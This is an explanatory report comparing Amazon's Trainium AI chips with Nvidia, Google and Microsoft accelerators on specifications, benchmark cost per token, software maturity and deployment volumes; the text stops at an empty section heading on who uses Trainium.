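# Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs: performance, cost, volume and bargaining power

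## What is Trainium, and how does it compare on paper with Nvidia, Google and Microsoft chips?

Trainium is a family of AI chips that Amazon designs for its own data centres and rents out through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The chips are designed by Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015 and which also makes Graviton, a general-purpose processor. The first Trainium appeared in 2022, Trainium2 in 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025. Trainium4 is due in 2027. Most AI companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Amazon wants Trainium to do the same work for less money and is not trying to build the fastest single chip.

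According to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Amazon designs for performance per total cost of ownership, which is the work a chip does in an hour divided by what it costs to buy, power, house and connect for that hour. A designer can raise that ratio by making the chip faster or cheaper, and Annapurna puts more weight on making it cheaper. It mounts Trainium3 on an organic base layer that costs much less than silicon, and it leaves its design partners far less profit than Broadcom earns on comparable custom chips. A Trainium chip with half the speed of an Nvidia GPU can therefore still be a success if it costs well under half as much to own.

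### The terms and the numbers

Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Microsoft's Maia are accelerators, chips that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Customers use them for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference runs the finished model to produce output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

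Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in petaflops (million billion operations per second). The figure depends on how many bits each number uses. Many chips process shorter numbers faster because they need smaller circuits and less data movement, but an 8-bit number (FP8) can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number (FP4) only 16. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Few models have zeros in the right places, so the speeds below are "dense" speeds, which assume no skipping.

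An accelerator keeps the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. A large model does not fit in one chip's HBM. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's own Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, those parameters need 1,100 gigabytes, the memory of eight Trainium3 chips. Makers therefore connect accelerators with links fast enough for the group to work as one machine. Amazon calls this group an UltraServer, and Nvidia's version is the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Beyond the group, data travels over a much slower network. For the 64-chip Trainium2 UltraServer, *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) puts the difference in speed at a factor of about 26.

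| Accelerator | Year | FP8, petaflops | FP4, petaflops | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Linked group, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 1.3 | no FP4 | 96 | 2.9 | 64 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 144 | 4.9 | 144 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | no FP4 | 80 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin (Vera Rubin) | 2026 | about 17 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 72 |
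| Google Ironwood (7th-generation TPU) | 2025 | 4.6 | no FP4 | 192 | 7.4 | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | announced 2026 | about 6.3 | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 9,600 |
| Google TPU 8i | announced 2026 | about 10.1 | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 1,152 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | over 5 | over 10 | 216 | 7 | 6,144 |

These are the makers' own peak figures, per chip. The Trainium3 speed figure is from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, and the memory and group size are from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* compares Trainium2 and Trainium3 with Blackwell Ultra, and Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* compares Rubin with the new TPUs. Nvidia also quotes 50 petaflops for Rubin in FP4 inference, but that is not a plain dense speed.

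Google's row needs splitting because its newest chips are not yet on general sale. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page listed Ironwood as available and the eighth generation as "coming soon". That generation began with the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more in November, one with double the 8i's computing power and memory bandwidth. Most of the figures for the 8t and 8i come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by Google Cloud employees Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). They write that FP4 doubles the 8t's matrix speed, which implies about 6.3 petaflops at FP8. The 8i's FP8 speed is derived from the figure of 11.6 exaflops (11,600 petaflops) for a group of 1,152 chips in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

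The figures in the last column are the least comparable, because the chips are connected in different ways. In an NVL72 or a Trainium3 UltraServer, data passes through switches from any chip to any other. The 8t's 9,600 chips form a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects only to its neighbours, so data may have to hop through many chips. Gupta and Mugazambi count up to 16 hops across a grid of 1,024 chips, and say the 8i's different wiring cuts that to seven. Many hops matter little in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but they matter more in "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network that may sit on any chip in the group.

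### A Trainium3 UltraServer against an Nvidia rack

Chip for chip, Trainium3 has about half the FP8 speed of Blackwell Ultra. Amazon makes up the difference in numbers:

- Trainium3 UltraServer: 144 chips × 2.517 petaflops ≈ 362 petaflops
- GB300 NVL72: 72 GPUs × 5 petaflops = 360 petaflops

The two systems also have the same amount of memory, about 20.7 terabytes each, but the UltraServer has higher total memory bandwidth, at 706 terabytes a second compared with 576.

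Calling this a tie is slightly generous to Amazon, because its 144-chip machine, which SemiAnalysis calls the "NL72x2", spreads the chips over two racks of 72, whereas Nvidia fits its 72 GPUs into one. Amazon also has a smaller, air-cooled UltraServer with 64 chips and about 161 petaflops, less than half as many as a GB300 rack. Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into this version.

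Nvidia pulls ahead at FP4. Trainium3 accepts 4-bit numbers but multiplies them no faster than 8-bit ones, so the UltraServer stays at 362 petaflops. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which brings the GB300 rack to 1,080. Amazon would need three UltraServers to match that rack and seven to match a Vera Rubin rack, which reaches 72 × 35 = 2,520 petaflops. The GB300 rack also leads at 16 bits, a format still common in training, by 180 petaflops to 97. Tom's Hardware concludes that Nvidia's rack is the more universal machine, which seems fair. Amazon, however, regards FP8 as the industry's standard balance between accuracy and efficiency. How much the FP4 gap matters depends on how many customers can switch to 4 bits without making their models noticeably worse.

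Peak speed is a poor guide to how many tokens a chip will produce. The model Ergo, for example, uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, producing one token for one user means reading 55 gigabytes from memory and doing about 110 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Trainium3's arithmetic units could in principle do the operations for about 23,000 tokens a second, but its memory can deliver the parameters only about 89 times a second, so the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time. In practice the model spans several chips, but the ratio stays the same.

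Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that they share each read of the parameters. This helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens need different parts of the model. This is one reason Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that Trainium2's low ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth might be the right choice. Trainium3 can do about 510 FP8 operations for each byte it reads, while Blackwell Ultra can do 625 at FP8 and 1,875 at FP4. Much of that FP4 speed will go unused whenever memory is the bottleneck. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the amount of data read on both chips.

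AWS's figures for Nvidia's own chips show a similar pattern. On paper, Rubin is more than three times as fast as Blackwell Ultra at FP8 and 2.3 times as fast at FP4. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, put the gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin at two and a half times in inference and just under two times in training.

Software further reduces the share of peak performance that a chip delivers in practice. Programmers use CUDA to write for Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Neuron to write for Trainium. CUDA has matured over many years and with a huge number of users. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that they spent a couple of weeks using Trainium3 machines in the autumn of 2026. They liked the experience but hit a few bugs, and they judged Neuron to be far less mature than CUDA.

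### Tiles and threads

The two companies' chips also differ in how they do arithmetic. A chip processes a large matrix in blocks called tiles, and in Trainium the tile is the basic unit of work. Dedicated engines copy a tile from HBM into SRAM, a small, very fast memory on the processor. A matrix unit multiplies the tile and adds the result to a running total in a second SRAM buffer. When the total is complete, the chip writes it back. Amazon's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans these movements in advance.

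The matrix unit is a systolic array, a 128-by-128 grid of multipliers in which numbers pass from cell to cell, so that one read from memory feeds many multiplications. Trainium3 has eight cores, each with one grid of 16,384 cells. At FP8, each cell does four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second. That gives a peak speed of 2,517 teraflops, the same figure AWS publishes.

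Nvidia originally designed its GPUs for computer graphics. A GPU runs thousands of threads, small programs that each work on their own piece of data, which suits colouring pixels. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia then added AI hardware to this design to address one bottleneck at a time. The Volta generation of 2017 added units for multiplying tiles, Hopper (the H100's generation) added a unit for moving them, and Blackwell added a memory for adding up the results. The H100 has 528 small matrix units, while Trainium3 has eight large ones.

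With large units, a smaller share of the work goes to control. Trainium also has separate cores for exchanging data with other chips, while a GPU uses the same cores for that traffic and for arithmetic, so programmers have to tune the balance. Chen and colleagues found in tests that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot. They attribute Trainium3's lead over GB300 in inference per dollar to both the design and Amazon's low costs. Annapurna's engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments, so their account is well informed but not independent.

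Specialisation is risky because Annapurna must fix the proportions between matrix units, other arithmetic and communication years before it knows what models will look like. If it guesses wrong, one part of the chip sits idle while another slows everything down. Patel and colleagues raised this worry about Trainium2. To reduce the risk, Amazon includes general-purpose processors in each core, which can run ordinary C++ code for whatever the matrix unit handles badly. Nvidia's threads offer more of that flexibility from the start.

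### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

At its annual conference on 1 December 2026, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a system designed for inference that is limited mainly by memory. Inference has two stages. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's multipliers busy. In "decode", it writes the answer token by token, rereading its parameters each time. Trainium3SR uses Trainium3 for prefill and Amazon's own new chip, which relies on SRAM instead of HBM, for decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). In March, Amazon had announced a similar arrangement that paired Trainium with chips from the start-up Cerebras (Amazon, 2026).

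Amazon reports that its Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 on the combined system. Trainium3 has only 256 megabytes of SRAM in its cores, against 144 gigabytes of HBM, so a system that depends on SRAM needs either a lot of silicon or a careful choice of what to keep there. Trainium3SR therefore suits customers who will pay for quick answers, such as programmers waiting on a coding agent, but it is less clear that it would make every token cheaper. AWS offers it only in a limited preview so far.

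Trainium4 is the bigger step. When Amazon first described it in December 2025, the targets were at least six times Trainium3's FP4 speed, three times its FP8 speed and four times its memory bandwidth, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. A year later Garman raised them to ten times the FP4 speed and five times the bandwidth, with twice the memory and twice the power efficiency. Multiplying the Trainium3 figures in the table by these targets gives about 25 petaflops at FP4, 24.5 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with Rubin's 35 petaflops, 22 terabytes a second and 288 gigabytes.

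A single Trainium4 chip should come close to Rubin, with somewhat slower arithmetic and slightly higher bandwidth. If Amazon again links 144 of them, the group would reach about 3,600 petaflops at FP4, well above a Vera Rubin rack. Trainium4 looks weaker at FP8. The original target of three times Trainium3's speed would mean 7.6 petaflops per chip, less than half of Rubin's speed, and Haranas reports no newer target.

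The larger problem is that Amazon's best chip will reach its own data centres at least seven months after Nvidia's. Garman expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers in production in the second half of 2027, whereas AWS customers have been able to rent Vera Rubin since 1 December 2026, the day of the same keynote. Until Trainium4 arrives, Amazon has to compete using Trainium3, which means competing on price.

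### Whom each company builds for

Nvidia sells to a wide range of customers, including the cloud companies that design rival chips. Its GPUs have to handle work ranging from model training to scientific simulation, which favours a flexible design with high rated throughput in every number format.

Google builds TPUs for its own use first. It trains and runs its Gemini models on them, and it sized the TPU 8i's SRAM to suit large reasoning models in production. It also offers TPUs to outside customers, and Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* uses the slogan "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". Google Cloud customers can also choose Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines.

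Microsoft designed Maia 200 for inference and uses it mainly to run its own services, such as the Copilot assistant and the OpenAI models it hosts, so most customers use the chip only through a Microsoft product. On paper, Maia 200 has about twice Trainium3's FP8 speed and four times its FP4 speed.

Amazon's approach is closer to Google's. Customers can rent Trainium directly and program it themselves, or they can use a model through Bedrock, AWS's service for ready-made models, without knowing which chip runs it. Bedrock suits a chip whose software is still new, because Amazon's engineers adapt the models to the chip and customers see only the price and speed.

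## Is Trainium cheaper for the same work?

For inference, Trainium3 is probably cheaper than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs but probably not cheaper than Vera Rubin. In the most realistic public test so far, Trainium3 did about twice as much work per dollar as GB300. There is much less evidence on training.

"Work per dollar" here means performance per dollar, the measure Amazon designs for:

performance per dollar = tokens processed per chip-hour ÷ total cost of ownership per chip-hour

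The result depends heavily on which cost goes into the bottom of that fraction, because an hour on an AI chip has several prices.

### What Amazon pays and what its customers pay

SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimates that owning a chip costs $1.05 an hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for GB300 (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). The estimates assume a hyperscaler buying in volume, and Amazon's actual costs may differ.

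Nvidia's selling price is one part of that cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates it at roughly $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU for GB300. For Trainium, Amazon pays only what its manufacturers and design partners charge. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000 for a Trainium2 chip.

AWS's customers pay rent, which is far higher than the cost of ownership and only loosely tied to it. Spheron, which competes with AWS in renting out GPUs, lists AWS's price for eight B200 GPUs at $113.93 an hour, or about $14.24 each. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a GB200, which contains the same GPU, costs $1.86 an hour. Large customers presumably negotiate lower prices, and AWS rents out spare B200s for about $2.70 an hour.

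The test below uses the cost of ownership, so any savings go first to Amazon. Customers benefit only if AWS passes them on.

### The AgentX test

Until August 2026, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark, InferenceX, measured chips on single requests of fixed length, typically 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, argue that such requests no longer resemble real traffic, most of which now comes from agents that work in many steps. Their new test, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including the pauses for tools and the bursts of work when an agent starts helpers. The first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

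Most of that input repeats what the model read in the previous step. A server can store its intermediate results for the repeated text in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. SemiAnalysis explains that AgentX therefore tests the whole system, because the result depends on the size of the cache, how fast chips transfer cached data, and whether the software sends a request to the chip that already holds the right part of the cache.

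Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026. They were for GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running at FP4 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Faisal compares the results with those for Nvidia's GB300 and B300 and AMD's MI355X.

A server can process more tokens in total if each user accepts a slower stream, so AgentX reports a curve instead of a single score. The speed on that curve is one that nine users in ten get or exceed. Faisal gives Trainium3's lead over GB300 in tokens per dollar at four speeds. Multiplying each by the ratio of the hourly costs (1.05 ÷ 2.31) gives the comparison per chip:

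| Tokens a second for each user | Tokens per dollar, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 | Tokens per chip, Trainium3 ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The much-quoted figure of 2.28 is thus the top of the range:

2.31 ÷ 1.05 × 1.04 ≈ 2.29 (2.28 with the unrounded figure of 1.036)

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports the 4% lead but not the speed at which it holds. Calculations show that the lead is per chip and appears only near 250 tokens a second. At the other speeds, Trainium3 matches the GB300 or trails it by up to 10%. Nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from its lower hourly cost.

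Even so, a rough tie per chip is a surprisingly good result for Amazon, because GB300 has six times Trainium3's rated FP4 speed and about 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. Most of the input is already in the cache, so arithmetic speed probably matters less in this test than memory and communication between chips.

However, Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At peak performance, its 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for GB300. At 250 tokens a second, a median answer of 444 tokens takes only 1.8 seconds to write, so an extra 2.7 seconds is a long wait for someone watching an agent work. Chen and colleagues concede that the time to first token needs improvement, though they call Trainium3 very competitive on total time per request.

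The test also covered only one model, and SemiAnalysis labels the Trainium3 figures an "official preview" that may change as it validates them. A model that relies more on arithmetic could favour Nvidia. Better software could too, since engineers at every company involved keep tuning their systems for this benchmark.

Chen and colleagues found that, at every speed, Trainium3 had better performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. For new purchases, that exception is the most important limit on Trainium's advantage.

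### Nvidia's case

Nvidia accepts the yardstick. Nvidia argued in April 2026 that cost per token is the one measure of ownership cost that decides whether a business can run AI at a profit, and that its own systems have the lowest in the industry. Its formula is performance per dollar turned upside down:

cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

On GLM-5.3, at 130 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens a second per GB300 GPU. At $2.31 an hour, that comes to about 4 cents per million tokens. (The figure is so low because the count includes input tokens, most of them from the cache.)

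Nvidia complains that buyers pay too much attention to hourly cost and too little to the number of tokens. AMD's MI355X, for example, costs $1.50 an hour, about a third less than GB300. But at the same speed it processed only 9,599 tokens a second, so each token cost about 16% more. A cheaper chip saves money only if it is nearly as productive as the expensive one, as Trainium3 was when compared with GB300.

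Trainium may not be cheaper than Nvidia's Vera Rubin for the same work. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia reported that a Vera Rubin rack processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia took these measurements itself, using the AgentX sessions and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published them while SemiAnalysis's review was still pending.

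In July, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, published an earlier set of Rubin figures showing a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over GB200. SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) traced the gain to CoreWeave's baseline, which was GB200 running software from 2025. Against GB200 as it performed in July 2026, Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and three times cheaper at 200 to 250. It was five times cheaper only against GB300 at 300 tokens a second, a speed at which GB300 could barely serve the model. Nvidia's "up to 35 times" figure may also come from a speed near the older system's limit.

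Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's measurements, which came from a pre-production rack. The test used short single requests, and they thought it might understate Rubin's performance because Rubin's larger, faster memory should help most with long agent sessions.

It is hard to say how far ahead of Trainium3 this puts Rubin. Faisal reports that Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, according to Nvidia's own numbers on the AgentX dashboard. Since Trainium3 produces about twice as many as GB300, Rubin would have to do six or seven times as much work per dollar as GB300, the chip it replaces. Garman puts Rubin's gain over GB300 in inference at only two and a half times. In July SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning Rubin at $3.57 an hour and GB300 at $2.36. If Garman's figure is per GPU, then at those costs Rubin does about 1.65 times as much work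 per dollar as GB300, which would leave Trainium3 slightly ahead. Garman sells both chips and did not base his figure on AgentX, so Chen and colleagues' ranking is the better guide, but 3.3 times looks like the high end for Rubin's lead.

For training, Nvidia has published more evidence. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia led every test in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, and was the only company with results in all of them. MLPerf measures how fast a system trains a model to a set accuracy, but not how much the training costs.

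### Where the saving comes from

Most of the gap in hourly cost looks like Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost to memory, $1,100 to advanced packaging and less than 15% of the total to the processor itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, about five or six times the production cost. Epoch AI puts the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at around 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000.

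Epoch AI counts only the GPU module, without the server or rack, so the figure is not the cost of a working machine. It is still enough for a rough estimate of what the markup adds to an hour of use. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $35,000 for a B200 and runs it for five years, or 43,800 hours:

($35,000 − $6,400) ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ $0.65 an hour

Without Nvidia's 65-cent markup, GB200 would cost $1.21 instead of $1.86, not far above Trainium3's $1.05. This calculation ignores financing, and assuming a shorter chip life would make the markup even larger. It suggests that GB200 costs more mainly because of Nvidia's markup, not because Nvidia's chips are much more expensive to make and run than Amazon's.

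Amazon avoids most of this markup because it owns Annapurna and pays its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, comparatively little. Google pays its partner, Broadcom, more. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom makes Google's Ironwood chip for about $5,000 and sells it to Google for about $12,000, which is a large markup but much smaller than Nvidia's. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood had up to 50% better performance per dollar than B200 and B300 in a separate FP8 test on the model Qwen 3.5. A cloud company can evidently undercut Nvidia even if it pays its design partner more than Amazon does.

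Some of Nvidia's markup pays for designing chips and writing CUDA. Amazon also has to fund chip design at Annapurna and its Neuron software, and it spreads that expense over fewer chips, so it saves less than a comparison of production costs implies. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to other companies in 2027. Those buyers will presumably pay Amazon a markup, and Xie and colleagues think Nvidia's margins leave plenty of room for one.

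Chip design accounts for the rest. Trainium3's low purchase price would have been worth little if it had processed half as many tokens as GB300. SemiAnalysis attributes its throughput to the way Amazon's system spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. The chips must constantly exchange small amounts of data, and Ibarra and colleagues note that Blackwell's links take several times as long as Trainium's to deliver a message. Trainium3 can also use its full memory bandwidth on small pieces of data, which probably helps for the same reason.

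### The cost of leaving CUDA

None of these figures include the work of moving a model to a new chip. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that turns Python code into operations on the chip. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it ("eager mode"), so a researcher can stop at any line and check the values computed so far.

Until recently, PyTorch ran on Trainium through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which recorded operations without running them, built a graph of the whole computation and then compiled it. Users had to put markers in their training code to control when this happened. The add-on also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model over many chips, so users had to learn separate ones. Chen and Patel write that anyone coming from CUDA had to relearn how to write a training loop, and that adding the markers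 to existing research code put many people off.

In 2026 Amazon changed its approach with TorchNeuron, which makes Trainium a native PyTorch device. It supports eager mode, PyTorch's own compiler and the standard tools for using many chips. In principle, a user can move a program from Nvidia's GPUs to Trainium by replacing "cuda" with "neuron". Amazon hired the engineer who had led a similar project for Google's TPU, and it uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing. Chen and Patel prefer Amazon's profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, to Nvidia's.

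They still say Neuron is "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. PyTorch covers only the upper layer of the software. Below it are kernels, small programs that carry out particular operations on the chip, which engineers have spent years writing and tuning for Nvidia. A new kind of model often needs a kernel that nobody has written for Trainium. Trainium has therefore historically suited inference better than research. A company that serves a finished model can tune a few kernels and use them for months, while a researcher may try a different design every day and needs all of them to run.

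Amazon's early choices favoured engineers who tune their code for the chip. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that Trainium3 would at first let programmers address its eight cores only individually or in pairs. Expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted that control, but most research scientists would rather treat the chip as one device, as they do a GPU. Amazon did not plan to support that until mid-2026.

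Staying with Nvidia has a software cost too. Hopper kernels do not run on Blackwell, and Ibarra and colleagues recall that engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Blackwell kernels run on Rubin, though they need tuning to reach full speed. The next generation, Feynman, will require another rewrite.

Whether switching saves money depends mostly on scale. If one Trainium3 replaces one GB300, the owner saves $1.26 an hour, or about $11,000 a year. On 100 chips that is $1.1 million a year, and a small team of kernel engineers could easily cost that much. On 10,000 chips it is $110 million. A renter's saving depends on AWS's prices, but scale matters in the same way, which is why a company as large as Anthropic writes its own kernels for Trainium while a small laboratory stays with CUDA. Native PyTorch support reduces the number of chips needed to justify switching, and so do AI coding agents,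 which Chen and Patel say are already speeding up Amazon's own software work.

### What Amazon's customers are said to save

Amazon claims that Anthropic, Karakuri, Metagenomi, NetoAI, Ricoh and Splash Music have cut their training costs with Trainium by "up to 50%" compared with "alternatives". A saving of that size is plausible, since twice the performance per dollar would halve the cost of a job. But the AgentX test does not confirm Amazon's claim, because it measured inference rather than training.

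The "up to" in Amazon's claim may describe only the best of the six cases. Amazon also does not say which chips the alternatives were, how old they were or whether the customers counted the engineering work of switching. A low price for Trainium could also be a discount to win customers, which would be weak evidence about the chip itself.

The choice of alternative could explain the entire claimed saving. The cloud company Lambda rents out B200s for $4.99 to $5.29 an hour, according to Spheron's list. A customer paying AWS's list price of $14.24 could save more than 60% by renting the same GPU elsewhere, without rewriting any code.

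## How many Trainium chips are there, and why does Amazon still buy from Nvidia?

By early February 2026 Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, plus an unknown number of Trainium3s. Together, the Trainium2 chips have about a twelfth of the computing power of all the AI chips Nvidia sold between 2022 and October 2025. Amazon probably now adds more than a million Trainium chips a year. It also plans to install more than three million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2028, because many customers want them and Trainium alone does not meet demand.

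### How outsiders count the chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter, so Epoch AI can estimate how many GPUs Nvidia sold by dividing that revenue by an average price. It estimates the number of Google's TPUs in much the same way, using Broadcom's revenue. Amazon has so far only rented Trainium out, so there is no revenue from chip sales to divide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies instead on a statement from Amazon, the size of known data centres and analysts' figures.

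In January 2026, before Amazon made its statement, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Its main evidence was Project Rainier, the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite data and Amazon's announcements suggested that at the end of 2025 the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 chips and the one in Madison, Mississippi, about 320,000. To get from there to a total, Epoch AI had to assume that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The second range was a rough guess. The middle of each range gives:

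(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million

The published version of the calculation, a simulation that varies all the inputs, gives 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it adopted this number on 23 March, replacing its estimate of about 2.5 million. In January Epoch AI had been "relatively confident" that the total was above two million. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Amazon's count probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that this could add an error of about 10%.

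If the data-centre estimates and Amazon's total are both right, the two Rainier sites held 74% of all Trainium2 chips. That is close to the highest share Epoch AI's assumptions allowed (85% × 90% ≈ 77%). Either the sites held fewer chips than Epoch AI estimated, or Anthropic used an even larger share of Trainium2 chips than Epoch AI assumed. Amazon says Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which favours the second explanation.

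In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expresses the least confidence in its estimate for Trainium and the most in its estimate for Nvidia. Large data centres give a reliable minimum for the number of Trainium chips, but the central estimate has relied on indirect evidence, and few analysts cover the chip. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

Analysts' estimates also disagree. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 and 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives exactly Amazon's figure of 1.4 million, though the match must be partly luck because the forecast was made so early. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million chips in 2024 alone, counting both Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's older line of inference chips. That would mean about a million chips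 older than Trainium2, compared with about 200,000 based on SemiAnalysis's production figures. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the older chips have only about 30% of Trainium2's computing power on paper.

To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A Trainium2 counts as 0.674 of an H100, so 1.4 million of them equal about 940,000 H100s. The other two rows below add up quarterly estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026.

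| Accelerators | Period | Chips, millions | H100-equivalents, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2022 to October 2025 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Google TPUs | late 2022 to about October 2025 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 to early February 2026 | 1.4 | 0.94 |

The later end date slightly favors Amazon in this comparison, while the missing Trainium3 chips lower its total. The Nvidia row is the most reliable. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, nearly the same total.

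### What the chip business earns

Amazon's chip business had revenue of more than $25 billion a year as of the second quarter, a figure Amazon (2026) first announced in July. 智通财经's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese report on AWS's December conference, repeats the July figure. Revenue has probably risen since the second quarter, because it was still growing by more than 100% a year in the third.

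Much of this money does not come from Trainium. The figure also covers Graviton processors and Nitro, the chips that handle networking and security in AWS's servers, and Amazon does not publish the split. In February, Amazon gave a rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton together. By April the rate was over $20 billion, but that included Nitro. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said growth in the first quarter was nearly 40% (Amazon, 2026), which would have raised $10 billion to only about $14 billion. Unless the February figure was well above $10 billion, much of the increase came from adding Nitro.

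The $25 billion is also rental income, which Amazon receives over the years a chip is in use, whereas Nvidia books the full price when it sells a GPU. Jassy estimated in the spring that a separate company selling the same year's chips to AWS and others would have revenue of about $50 billion a year. Outsiders cannot check his estimate because it depends on prices no one has yet paid. By comparison, Nvidia's AI computing revenue ran at an annual rate of about $148 billion from February to October 2025.

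### Who uses Trainium

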